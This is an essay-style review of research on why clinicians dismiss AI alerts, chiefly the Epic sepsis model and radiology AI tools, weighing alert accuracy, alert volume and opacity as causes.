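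The same problem appeared with alerts that doctors did receive. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Alerts fired in 7,183 visits, and 2,253 of those patients had sepsis at some point, a positive predictive value of 31%. Counting only sepsis that occurred within six hours, just 7.6% of alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes, and about half of the correct alerts arrived after sepsis had begun.

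This problem is different from false alarms. Nearly a third of an emergency doctor's alerts could be for patients with sepsis, and she could still learn nothing from most of them.

### The surge in alerts during COVID-19

Wong and colleagues counted sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals, including at most one per patient per day. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later, the hospitals were getting 1,504 alerts a day.

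Michigan's nurses complained and the university paused its alerts during this surge. Version 1 had been just as opaque in February 2020, when the alerts were running normally, so opacity alone cannot explain why the university paused them in April. Alert volume is a much more likely explanation, although the nurses were also caring for sicker patients under exceptional strain. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra alerts were wrong. Many of the patients were seriously ill, so even correct alerts may have interrupted nurses about patients they were already watching.

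Michigan resumed live alerts with version 1 after the pause, then changed to version 2 in November 2024. By the definition used here, the pause was an interruption in use rather than abandonment.

### Differences between hospitals

The model performed worse at some hospitals than at others. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in very sick patients.

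*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies, including this one and the Michigan test, and reports an average AUROC of 0.65. Nearly all of the variation among the results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. Clinicians at one hospital may therefore have had good reason to ignore alerts that were worth reading at another.

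### Version 2

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own patients. It is more complex than version 1, and nobody can read its workings off a list of weights.

Version 2 is also more accurate than version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients version 2 flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. Version 2 also seems to have largely fixed the problem of late alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians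 showed signs of suspecting sepsis, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and the median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems.

The share of alerts that were false still depended on how common sepsis was. MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than Oregon Health & Science University (0.92 against 0.85) but a lower positive predictive value (20% against 26%), because only 1.8% of its encounters involved sepsis, compared with 6.4% at Oregon.

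The burden on staff also looks heavier when counted in alerts instead of patients. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff at the four systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would cut the total substantially but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Version 2 also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count. The study therefore excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the hospitals would have had no useful prediction for them.

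*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a sepsis model's measured performance depends on which scores are counted. The study analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when it used each patient's highest score before sepsis, as most evaluations do, but 0.62 when it used every score separately. The positive predictive value dropped from 14.5% to 4%. A patient who stays for a week has hundreds of scores, and a nurse has to decide what to do about each one without knowing whether it will be the highest.

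Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham before deciding whether to show it to clinicians. Its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition they had trained it on, a threshold that caught 82% of cases had a positive predictive value of 11.4%. That was almost the same as version 1 at Michigan, though version 2 caught far more of the cases. Nurses would have had to check nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order.

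Hospitals have been slow to drop the older model despite these results. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 and that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. An institution can keep running a tool for years after researchers have found it inaccurate, and possibly after its own staff have stopped paying attention to it.

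### What clinicians said and did

Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed ten Chicago clinicians who used version 1, which their hospital had been running for more than two years. All five who saw the alert once a day or less liked it. Of the five who saw it more often, one liked it, two were neutral and two disliked it. Both groups saw the same alert with the same unclear reasons, so something else probably explains much of the difference. Frequency is the obvious candidate, but the groups were tiny, and people who see many alerts may also have sicker patients or more experience. The more experienced clinicians viewed the alert less favourably, perhaps because they trusted their own ability to spot sepsis.

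Many of the clinicians' complaints were about where and when the alert appeared. Intensive care staff found the constant alerts stressful. The alerts helped with new admissions but were predictable, and therefore useless, after operations. Clinicians disliked getting them on the mobile computers they wheeled between patients, especially in an emergency. They also wanted to look through the patient's chart before answering, but had to leave the alert to do so and could not get back to it.

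The Chicago clinicians gave several reasons for dismissing alerts. A better explanation could most plausibly help when an alert conflicted with their own assessment, because it might show them something they had overlooked. It would help much less when a doctor was resuscitating another patient. Unclear reasons for an alert also hindered discussion between nurses and doctors, which could not be detected by counting dismissed pop-ups.

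Five physicians and a nurse who had used the Epic model judged it more harshly when they described how they diagnose sepsis for *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). They regarded it as useless, or even as an intimidating "competitor". Zhang and colleagues argue that the model helps with the wrong part of the job. A doctor forms hypotheses, orders tests, revises her hypotheses as the results come in, and then decides. The Epic alert addresses the final decision, but she is usually short of information.

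On this view, the alert fails even if it is accurate and well explained. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype that projects how the patient's risk may develop, shows how uncertain the projection is and suggests which missing lab test would reduce the uncertainty most. Six clinicians who tried it were keen to adopt it. That is weak evidence that clinicians would keep using it, because people are often polite about prototypes. The researchers also recruited their interviewees through colleagues and acquaintances, which might have brought in people with similar opinions.

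According to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), the Epic model produced over 140,000 alerts at Yale New Haven Health in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of them. That is about 60 of 460 alerts a day. AgileMD sells eCART, the rival tool that Yale adopted, and its page summarises a talk by a Yale nurse practitioner. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, repeats the 13% for "one major system" but cites a paper whose lead author co-founded AgileMD. There seems to be no independent confirmation of the figure.

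The 13% figure may well be accurate, since Yale's staff had access to the logs, but it is hard to interpret. If an alert fires repeatedly until someone responds, a nurse who answers the fifth one has dealt with the patient, yet uptake is only 20%. Clinicians can also acknowledge an alert without agreeing with it. The 13% is close to the share of alerts that were right at Michigan, but nobody has shown that Yale's staff responded to the right ones.

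The figure was much higher at Saint Louis University Hospital in 2019, where the director of clinical chemistry told Aquino that staff responded to probably 50% to 60% of the Epic alerts within 30 minutes. The hospital had been using the model for less than a year and was watching response rates closely. Both hospitals had an Epic model with much the same reputation for opacity, so opacity can't explain most of the difference, if it is real. The cause could be the higher threshold on the wards in Saint Louis, the novelty of the tool or the way each hospital counted.

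### Separating the causes

The Michigan figures give a rough estimate of how much a better explanation could have achieved. Of the 181 alerts per 1,000 admissions, 158 were false. About 18 more were for patients with sepsis whom clinicians treated in time without seeing the alerts, because the study excluded stays in which alerts could appear. That leaves about 5 of the 181 alerts for patients whom clinicians went on to treat late. A clinician who understood the model perfectly would have been right to take no further action on nearly all the others. We should therefore expect low uptake of this tool even if it were fully transparent.

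Missing explanations could still have mattered for those five patients. If nurses had learned to dismiss every alert, a clear reason might have made them stop at the right one and helped them discuss the patient with a doctor. Reasons could also have saved time on the other alerts. If an alert had listed a new antibiotic order as its main reason, the nurse would have known at once that a doctor was already treating the patient. No published study of the Epic model compares alerts with and without such reasons, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

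The other causes are just as hard to separate. The false alarms, late alerts and interruptions all came through the same pop-up, and raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would have made the alerts later. Interviews with ten clinicians in Chicago suggest that each of these faults annoyed people, but we can't tell from them which fault reduced use the most.

The best opportunity to isolate the effect of accuracy came when the four health systems in the 2026 study replaced version 1 with version 2, because they changed the model that triggered the alerts without changing the rest of the workflow. Staff should have started responding more often if they had ignored the alerts mainly because they were inaccurate, but not if the main reason was that they couldn't follow the model's reasoning, since version 2 was more complex. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of alerts,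 but not how staff responded. Hospitals such as Yale and Saint Louis have counted responses to their own alerts, so the four systems may well have the records needed for the comparison.

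## Why do clinicians stop responding to alerts, and does accuracy fix it?

When clinicians dismiss alerts, hospitals tend to blame alert fatigue, a term that covers two processes. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, call them overload and desensitisation. Overload means a clinician gets more alerts than she has the time or attention to sort, so she dismisses useful ones along with the rest. Desensitisation means she responds less to an alert the more often she has seen it, perhaps because she has learned that it is usually irrelevant.

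The two problems also need different remedies. If clinicians are overloaded, the hospital should send fewer alerts, and responses ought to recover fairly soon. If they are desensitised, they may go on ignoring a familiar alert after it has improved, and the hospital may have to retire it or change how it looks.

### Testing overload against desensitisation

Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The alerts followed fixed rules and did not use AI. Some were reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and others warned of drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, a rate that could hardly fall further, so the reminders are more informative.

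Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits per clinician made no detectable difference.

The first of these effects is large enough that an extra reminder reduces the total number a clinician accepts. If she gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, she accepts 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would lower her acceptance rate to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and a fifth would lower it to 9.8%, or 0.49 per visit.

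That assumes the extra reminders cause the fall, which a comparison between clinicians can't establish. In one result that points the other way, clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, nearly twice as many for each additional warning. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference between patients explains this, such as how many medicines they take. If so, unmeasured differences could also account for part of the 30%.

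Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. If clinicians were becoming desensitised to each new reminder, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. That happened with only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and more of those patients had probably already been vaccinated at a pharmacy later in the season, which could explain the decline. Six reminders make a weak test, though, and these clinicians were already getting thousands of alerts a year. They may have become desensitised to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

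The finding about repeats fits either account. Ancker and colleagues count repeats as overload, because each one takes effort to dismiss and rarely contains anything new. But a clinician who sees many pointless repeats may also learn to stop reading alerts. The study therefore supports cutting repeats more strongly than it supports either theory of why they do harm.

Clinicians who have given up on an alert may no longer find it tiring, so asking staff how tired they are of alerts won't establish why they stop responding. One hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

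### Matching an alarm's reliability

Laboratory research supports the idea that people learn how far to trust an alarm. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

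Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 12 of every 100 sepsis alerts are correct, about the rate for the Epic model at Michigan. A nurse who matches her response rate to that accuracy will answer 12 of the 100 at random and find one or two patients with sepsis. If the hospital doubles the positive predictive value to 24%, she will answer 24 of every 100 alerts and find about six. She finds more patients with better accuracy because she answers more alerts and a larger share of them are correct.

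Real nurses should do better than that, since they can look at the patient or the chart before deciding, and they may care more about the outcome than students at a computer. Still, clinicians seem to respond less to unreliable alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Several linked frequent false alerts to slower or fewer responses, and some projects disabled the alarms because earlier experience had shown that nurses could not sustain the burden.

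### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

A nurse has good reason to check an alert if the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

positive predictive value × benefit of acting on a correct alert > cost of checking

Suppose checking a patient takes a nurse 10 minutes that she would otherwise spend on other patients, and treating one case of sepsis earlier is worth 100 minutes of her ordinary work. If 12% of alerts are correct, a check is worth 12 minutes on average and takes 10, so she should check every alert. If only 8% are correct, a check is worth 8 minutes, so she should ignore every alert unless something else about the patient worries her.

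Now suppose the alerts are still as accurate, with 12% correct, but a doctor is already treating half of the patients they correctly flag. The nurse can bring treatment forward for only 6 patients in every 100 she checks, so a check is worth 6 minutes and she is better off ignoring the alerts.

The weak point in this calculation is the 100 minutes. Because sepsis can kill, a hospital might reasonably value earlier treatment at 500 minutes of ordinary nursing. Each alert in even the last set would then be worth 30 minutes. The time an alert takes also matters more at some moments than others. A nurse may easily spare ten minutes on a quiet night, but not while another patient is being resuscitated. A nurse and a hospital manager could therefore disagree about the same alert without either misunderstanding it.

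Clinicians may be right to ignore a poor tool, and a hospital that persuades nurses to answer the tool's alerts may make care worse. But dismissing an alert can also be a mistake. Ancker and colleagues note that clinicians often have good reasons for overriding alerts, yet researchers have linked some overrides to serious harm, including deaths. A response rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians were right to dismiss the alerts.

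### Accurate alerts that add nothing

A sepsis alert at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals in Philadelphia avoided some of the usual faults. Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) built it with a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, and set the threshold to give about ten alerts a day across three hospitals with more than 1,500 beds. In testing, 29% of flagged patients developed severe sepsis or septic shock, far more than with the Epic model at Michigan. The tradeoff was that the alert caught only 26% of cases. Each alert included recent lab results and 48 hours of vital signs, but did not show how the model weighted them.

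Clinicians were still unimpressed. *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey that 180 nurses and 107 prescribers (doctors and others who can order treatment) answered within six hours of an alert. The survey covered 362 alerts over six weeks, starting five months after the system's launch.

| | Nurses | Prescribers |
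|---|---|---|
| Found something new about the patient after the alert | 24% | 13% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's sepsis risk | 55% | 62% |
| Reported a change in management | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

This tool produced nine alerts a day for a whole hospital, so it can't have caused much overload by itself. A lack of new information is a better explanation. When the alert fired, 40% of prescribers but only 13% of nurses thought the patient had sepsis, so it was more often news to the nurses, who also acted on it more often. An earlier conference abstract on the same alert, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, reports that clinicians who found it unhelpful complained that it had irrelevant triggers and flagged abnormalities they already knew about.

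Half of the nurses and 70% of the prescribers didn't respond to the survey, and those who did may not have remembered or recognised an alert's influence on them. The hospitals' records suggest that the alerts had some influence. Giannini and colleagues compared a silent period, when the model ran without notifying anyone, with the months after alerts began. Clinicians had already ordered at least two of antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test for 27% of flagged patients, and for these patients the time to intensive care transfer did not differ significantly between the two periods. Among the other patients, the median time to transfer fell from 24 hours to 8. Deaths did not change significantly in either group. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have sped up the transfers, but the pattern is consistent with alerts helping mainly when nobody yet suspects sepsis.

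Other alerts have had the same problem. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* reports a survey of 22 clinicians who had received an alert about a possible severe lung injury. 45% agreed that the alert gave them diagnostic information, but none thought it had shortened the time to diagnosis.

The trainees at Penn State Hershey, where the sepsis advisor was little used, complained about alerts for patients already on treatment almost as often as they complained about false alarms. Perfect accuracy would eliminate the false alarms but not the alerts for patients already on treatment.

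### Do responses recover when alerts improve?

Nobody has published data on how staff responded when hospitals replaced version 1 of the Epic model with version 2. The studies of other improved alerts all either changed something besides accuracy or lacked a proper baseline.

After one children's hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to Ancker and colleagues, so they accepted 14% of alerts instead of 7%. Removing the alerts could explain the whole change by itself. If pharmacists accept 7 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they accept 7 of the remaining 50, or 14%, without treating any alert differently. To show that people have started paying attention again, a hospital would have to track responses to the alerts it kept.

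*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compares 15 participants who had a patient monitor's default alarm limits with 15 who had limits suited to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. This is direct evidence that better alarms get more responses, but the study was small and couldn't separate the effect of having fewer alarms from the effect of having more relevant ones.

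In Philadelphia, the random forest replaced an older alert based on simple rules, which allows a rough comparison over a longer period. Guidi, Clark and colleagues (2015) surveyed clinicians about the older alert in *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning and Response System*. In that survey, 56% of nurses and 44% of prescribers reported a change in management after an alert, compared with 30% and 9% for the random forest. Nurses found the two about equally helpful, but the share of prescribers who found the alert helpful fell from 33% to 16%.

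A better method therefore didn't win clinicians over, but the comparison isn't fair. Guidi and colleagues surveyed staff one month after launch, when the alert was still a novelty, while the later survey began after five months. Staff may also have become quicker to spot sepsis in the years between, so the new alert would have given them less new information.

Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in Louisiana, tried to get more from the Epic model without replacing it. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ochsner limited pop-ups to patients at high or very high risk and silenced them for 24 hours after most responses. The nurses' alert highlighted abnormal results and included questions about whether the symptoms suggested infection, whether at least two signs of it were present, and whether any organ was failing. A nurse who answered yes to all three could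 start a treatment protocol, with a checklist and timer visible to the whole team.

Fixler and colleagues report an "alert-to-action ratio" of 16.46%, against 8.4% to 12.1% for all the group's alerts. The ratio is hard to interpret because it counts only patients for whom staff answered yes to all three screening questions. Between March and September 2022, staff at 14 sites started 1,959 screenings, answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients, and began the protocol for 39 of those 237. As a share of all screenings, 39 is only 2%, but that understates how often staff used the tool properly, because a nurse who examines a patient and answers no has also done so.

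The comparison with other alerts doesn't show an improvement either, because a sepsis warning and a vaccine reminder differ in much more than design. There is no figure for how staff responded to Ochsner's earlier sepsis alerts. Fixler and colleagues suggest that a tool can succeed regardless of the model behind it, but without that baseline, their results can't support the claim.

The staff who screened the 237 patients judged that 182 (77%) were already receiving appropriate treatment. The alerts had picked out patients who did look septic, but for most of them there was nothing left to do. Of the other 55 patients, 39 (71%) got the protocol. Once staff agreed that a patient probably had sepsis and nobody was treating it, they usually acted.

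Future models will be more accurate, but that may not be enough to make their alerts worth answering. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan et al., 2026) cites a review of 98 AI models for sepsis with an average AUROC of 0.87. It also describes a model that uses clinicians' notes as well as the usual data. Twelve hours before sepsis begins, this model detects 87% of cases and correctly clears 87% of patients without it. On a ward where 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it would flag 17 of those 20, along with 127 patients who don't develop it. Its positive predictive value would be 12%, the same as the old Epic model's at Michigan, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

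A late improvement may also go unnoticed. A nurse who closes every alert within two seconds won't find out that twice as many are now correct. A resident doctor quoted in *Stakeholder Perspectives on an Inpatient Hypoglycemia Informatics Alert* said an alert for low blood sugar should be highly accurate from its first day, or else "you risk people developing an attitude that they're not going to pay attention". If she is right, a hospital that improves a model should tell its staff, and perhaps give the alert a new name and appearance.

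### Accuracy or explanation?

In choice experiments, people choose repeatedly between imaginary tools that differ in features such as accuracy, speed and price, and researchers estimate from the choices how much each feature matters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (2026), reviewed 27 such studies of health care AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 applications, and the way a tool presented its results was the least important in 9. However, only 7 of the studies involved health professionals, and presentation is a broader category than explanation. Ease of use mattered more for decision support, the category closest to sepsis alerts, than for other clinical uses.

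von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, ran one of these experiments with 114 German radiologists. Time saved accounted for 38% of the weight in their choices and diagnostic quality for 22%. The radiologists would have paid about €5 more per scan for a tool that cut diagnosis time by 50% instead of 10%, and about €3 more for one that found abnormalities they would have missed.

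Every tool in the experiment was at least as accurate as the radiologists, so the results don't show that radiologists care little about accuracy. von Wedel and Hagist had planned to include less accurate tools but dropped them because the experts who tried an early version avoided those tools whatever else they offered. Radiologists seem to reject tools that are less accurate than they are and, among the rest, to give speed more weight than accuracy. Explanation was not one of the features tested, so the experiment can't rank it against the others.

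Two other studies did compare accuracy with explanation. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 86% of 36 members of the public preferred an AI system that favoured accuracy over explanation for diagnosing stroke, and 92% did for matching kidneys to patients. They were less willing to make that trade for hiring and criminal justice. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most clinicians interviewed about software that reads heart tracings felt they didn't need to know how it reached a result. "I actually want to know less, because we are overwhelmed with so many things," one said. A few disagreed, saying explanations would increase their trust or help them learn the software's weaknesses.

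Those clinicians set the condition that high accuracy be guaranteed, and no sepsis alert comes with that guarantee. When four alerts in five are false, a nurse has to work out which one is true, and the reasons behind each alert might help her. She could therefore prefer an accurate tool without explanations to an inaccurate one with them, and still want explanations from the inaccurate tool she has.

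## What is the evidence that opacity makes clinicians dismiss AI results?

Opacity becomes a problem when an AI tool's result conflicts with the clinician's own view, because she has little reason to ask how the tool reached a result she agrees with. If a colleague had read the same scan differently, she could ask him to point out what he saw, and one of them might change their mind. She can't question the tool in the same way. She could adopt its result anyway, but she is responsible for the diagnosis and may have to defend it. She could investigate, but that takes time. Keeping her original view has no immediate downside for her. According to the opacity account, clinicians therefore set aside many results that would have been worth using.

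Knowing that a tool is accurate doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a radiologist and a tool are each right about whether there is a tumour on about 90% of scans, and their mistakes are unrelated. She is right and the tool is wrong on 9% of scans (0.9 × 0.1), and the reverse is true on another 9%. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so she needs information about that particular scan to decide between them. An explanation could provide it, for example by showing that the tool had flagged a rib.

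By the same arithmetic, she also has a reason to dismiss results that is unrelated to opacity. If she is right 95% of the time and the tool 85%, she is right in about 77% of their disagreements. Unless she can tell which disagreements the tool is right about, she should keep to her own view every time. An explanation could still help her recognise some of the 23% in which the tool is right.

### Three radiology departments

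The most detailed field evidence comes from Lebovitz and colleagues. They spent ten months in a large US teaching hospital from January 2019, where they watched 40 radiologists for over 500 hours, took notes on more than 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews. One department used an AI tool to look for lung cancer, another used one to look for breast cancer, and a third used one to estimate the "bone age" of children whose growth or puberty was delayed. All three tools used neural networks, had performed well in published tests and gave no reasons for their results. In every department, radiologists formed their own opinion before they looked at the tool's result.

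| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main images | CT scan in thin slices | Mammograms in two and three dimensions | One X-ray of the hand |
| What the tool showed | A circle around each suspected nodule | A symbol on each suspicious area | An age in years and months |
| Radiologists' doubt beforehand | High | High | Lower |
| Usual response to a conflicting result | Investigated it and regularly changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the result | Looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed the diagnosis |

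The lung radiologists were searching for nodules, small white spots that are easy to confuse with blood vessels and bone. In most cases, the spots the tool circled didn't match their own findings, usually because it had circled extra ones. They couldn't see why it had chosen one spot and not another, so they found their own ways to check. They zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether the spot continued as a vessel, changed the contrast to judge its density, and compared it with earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation".

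One radiologist examined three spots that the AI tool had marked and he had not, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another worked out that two marks were on normal bone. When the AI results failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist phoned the technician and put the scan aside while she waited for the results. A senior colleague called the tool "mission-critical".

The breast radiologists each evaluated over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. Their tool put a star on a suspected mass, a triangle on suspected calcifications (flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) and a plus sign where it found both. Most of its results also conflicted with the radiologists' own, again mainly because of extra marks. One radiologist, comparing the calcifications the tool had marked with those it had not, said, "They all look identical to me."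 She and her colleagues usually dismissed the extra marks as false positives after a quick look. They also disregarded the tool when it did not mark an area that worried them, because they would not cancel a biopsy over a missing mark.

Some of these dismissals may have been mistakes. In one case, a radiologist recalled a patient for more imaging of an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged the area benign a week later. The tool may have been right, in which case relying on it would have spared the patient a visit, but nobody had the long-term outcomes needed to be sure.

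Radiologists estimate a child's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook of standard images spaced a year apart. The hospital's AI tool entered its estimate directly into the report, and this roughly matched the radiologist's in about a third of cases. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the tool's estimate was close to 10. She checked the same X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer. She and her colleagues wondered which bones the tool relied on, and how it could produce a figure like 11 years and 8 months when they worked in whole years.

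### The same opacity, different use

Opacity could explain much of this. Radiologists in all three departments complained that they couldn't see the reasons for a result, and conflicting results made them less certain. In two departments, they mostly kept to their own view. But in the third, radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses because of the lung tool, which gave no reasons either. If the three tools were equally opaque, opacity alone can't explain why only one department used the results.

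Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three factors might explain the differences between departments: how much a tool reduced radiologists' doubts, how much time they had, and how much they could learn from their other imaging tools. All three were favorable in the lung department, whereas breast radiologists were extremely short of time. Bone-age radiologists had less doubt to begin with and only one flat image to check a result against. The researchers did not find that attitudes to AI differed much between departments, so greater enthusiasm among lung radiologists seems an unlikely explanation. With only three departments, though, the study can't separate the effects of these factors.

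The lung tool also helped radiologists spot nodules, which they found harder than judging whether the nodules were dangerous. Breast radiologists found it hardest to judge whether an abnormality was malignant, and each extra mark from their tool gave them another one to judge. One of them said the tool detected small calcifications better than she did but also marked many that didn't matter.

Time pressure alone could explain much of what happened in the breast department. At three minutes each, 100 patients take five hours. If the tool added two marks per patient (an invented figure) and each took 30 seconds to check properly, the checks would add 100 minutes. An explanation that halved the time per check would save 50 of those minutes, but a radiologist who used it would still finish much later than a colleague who dismissed every mark at a glance. She would therefore need to believe the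 marks were worth checking.

In the bone-age department, dismissing a result may often have had no consequences. The child's doctors mainly need to know whether the bone age is normal or abnormal, and in published tests the tool agreed with radiologists on this in over 95% of cases. Many disagreements about the exact age therefore probably didn't change the conclusion. A radiologist had little reason to spend time on whether a boy's hand looked 9 or 10 if both were in the normal range.

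None of this rules out opacity as a contributing cause. It may matter mainly when clinicians lack the time or means to check a result themselves. If so, it would do little visible harm in the lung department and more in the other two. The bone-age tool fits this idea best, because a single number for a whole hand gives a radiologist nothing specific to examine. Marks on a scan at least show her where to look. In that sense the bone-age tool was more opaque than the other two, although Lebovitz and colleagues rate all three as similar. The breast tool fits less well, because it marked places that radiologists could zoom in on.

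The study also found that some radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments accepted results without much reflection. This is another problem for the opacity account, because a radiologist who can't see the reasons for a result may accept it just as easily as dismiss it. It is unclear how often this happened, because nearly all the episodes in the study are dismissals, and Lebovitz and colleagues don't count how often radiologists in each department changed a diagnosis.

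Lebovitz and colleagues still want hospitals to adopt tools that explain their results. They reject the view of the hospital's head of AI research, who told them that explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well. All three tools had good published results, yet even the lung radiologists didn't take a result on trust. But Lebovitz and colleagues expect explanations only to make it easier for clinicians to engage with a tool, not to make them willing to. Reading an explanation also takes time, and the tools gave radiologists a second opinion on every case, when they normally ask a colleague for one only if they are in serious doubt.

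### What clinicians say about explanations

Clinicians ask for explanations when researchers raise the subject. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, reviews 22 studies, 17 of them qualitative, of what health professionals want from AI. Sixteen dealt with explanations. In 12 of these, professionals wanted to know the reasons for individual results, and in 11 they wanted to know which patient data had affected the result, and how much. They were less interested in how a model works in general. In one study, clinicians wanted to look into the reasons only when a result was unexpected, as the opacity account would predict.

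The review can't establish how much explanations matter relative to other factors, because Liu and colleagues included only studies about explanations or about how well AI fits into clinical work. A study in which clinicians worried only about legal liability would not have qualified. The few surveys in the review were also very small. In one, about 10 of 39 medical staff and students in Greece named a poor understanding of the technology as a barrier, and about 7 named a lack of user-friendly software and support. Those who named poor understanding may have needed a training course rather than an explanation of each result.

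The review includes a case in which clinicians ignored an installed tool for reasons other than opacity. Doctors in rural Chinese clinics often disregarded its recommendations because it suggested medicines and tests, such as CT scans, that their clinics didn't have. Clearer explanations would not have solved that problem. The tool's window also covered a third of the screen whenever they opened a patient's record.

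Clinicians seem to want an explanation less when they can check the result without one. Khumalo and Alaqra's *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* reports interviews with 18 professionals in cancer care and one AI developer, most of whom were using, introducing or evaluating the tools they discussed. They did not see a lack of explanations as a major obstacle for tools that read images, because they could look at the same images themselves. "No, I don't need to know how it is done inside," one said. Some did want explanations, including from tools that predict what will happen to a patient. Sepsis scores make this kind of prediction, so the interviews are consistent with opacity mattering more for sepsis alerts than for scans.

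The same people described several failed or troubled projects, and opacity wasn't the cause in any of their examples. One hospital tested a commercial product before buying it, but it produced too many false positives once clinicians started using it. An in-house tool performed worse than its commercial rivals, and another was "a pain" to run because it was poorly connected to other systems. Radiologists at one institution resisted a tool that other institutions had accepted, because nobody had told them about it early enough. However, the sample included few people who didn't use AI, so it probably missed anyone who avoided AI altogether because of opacity.

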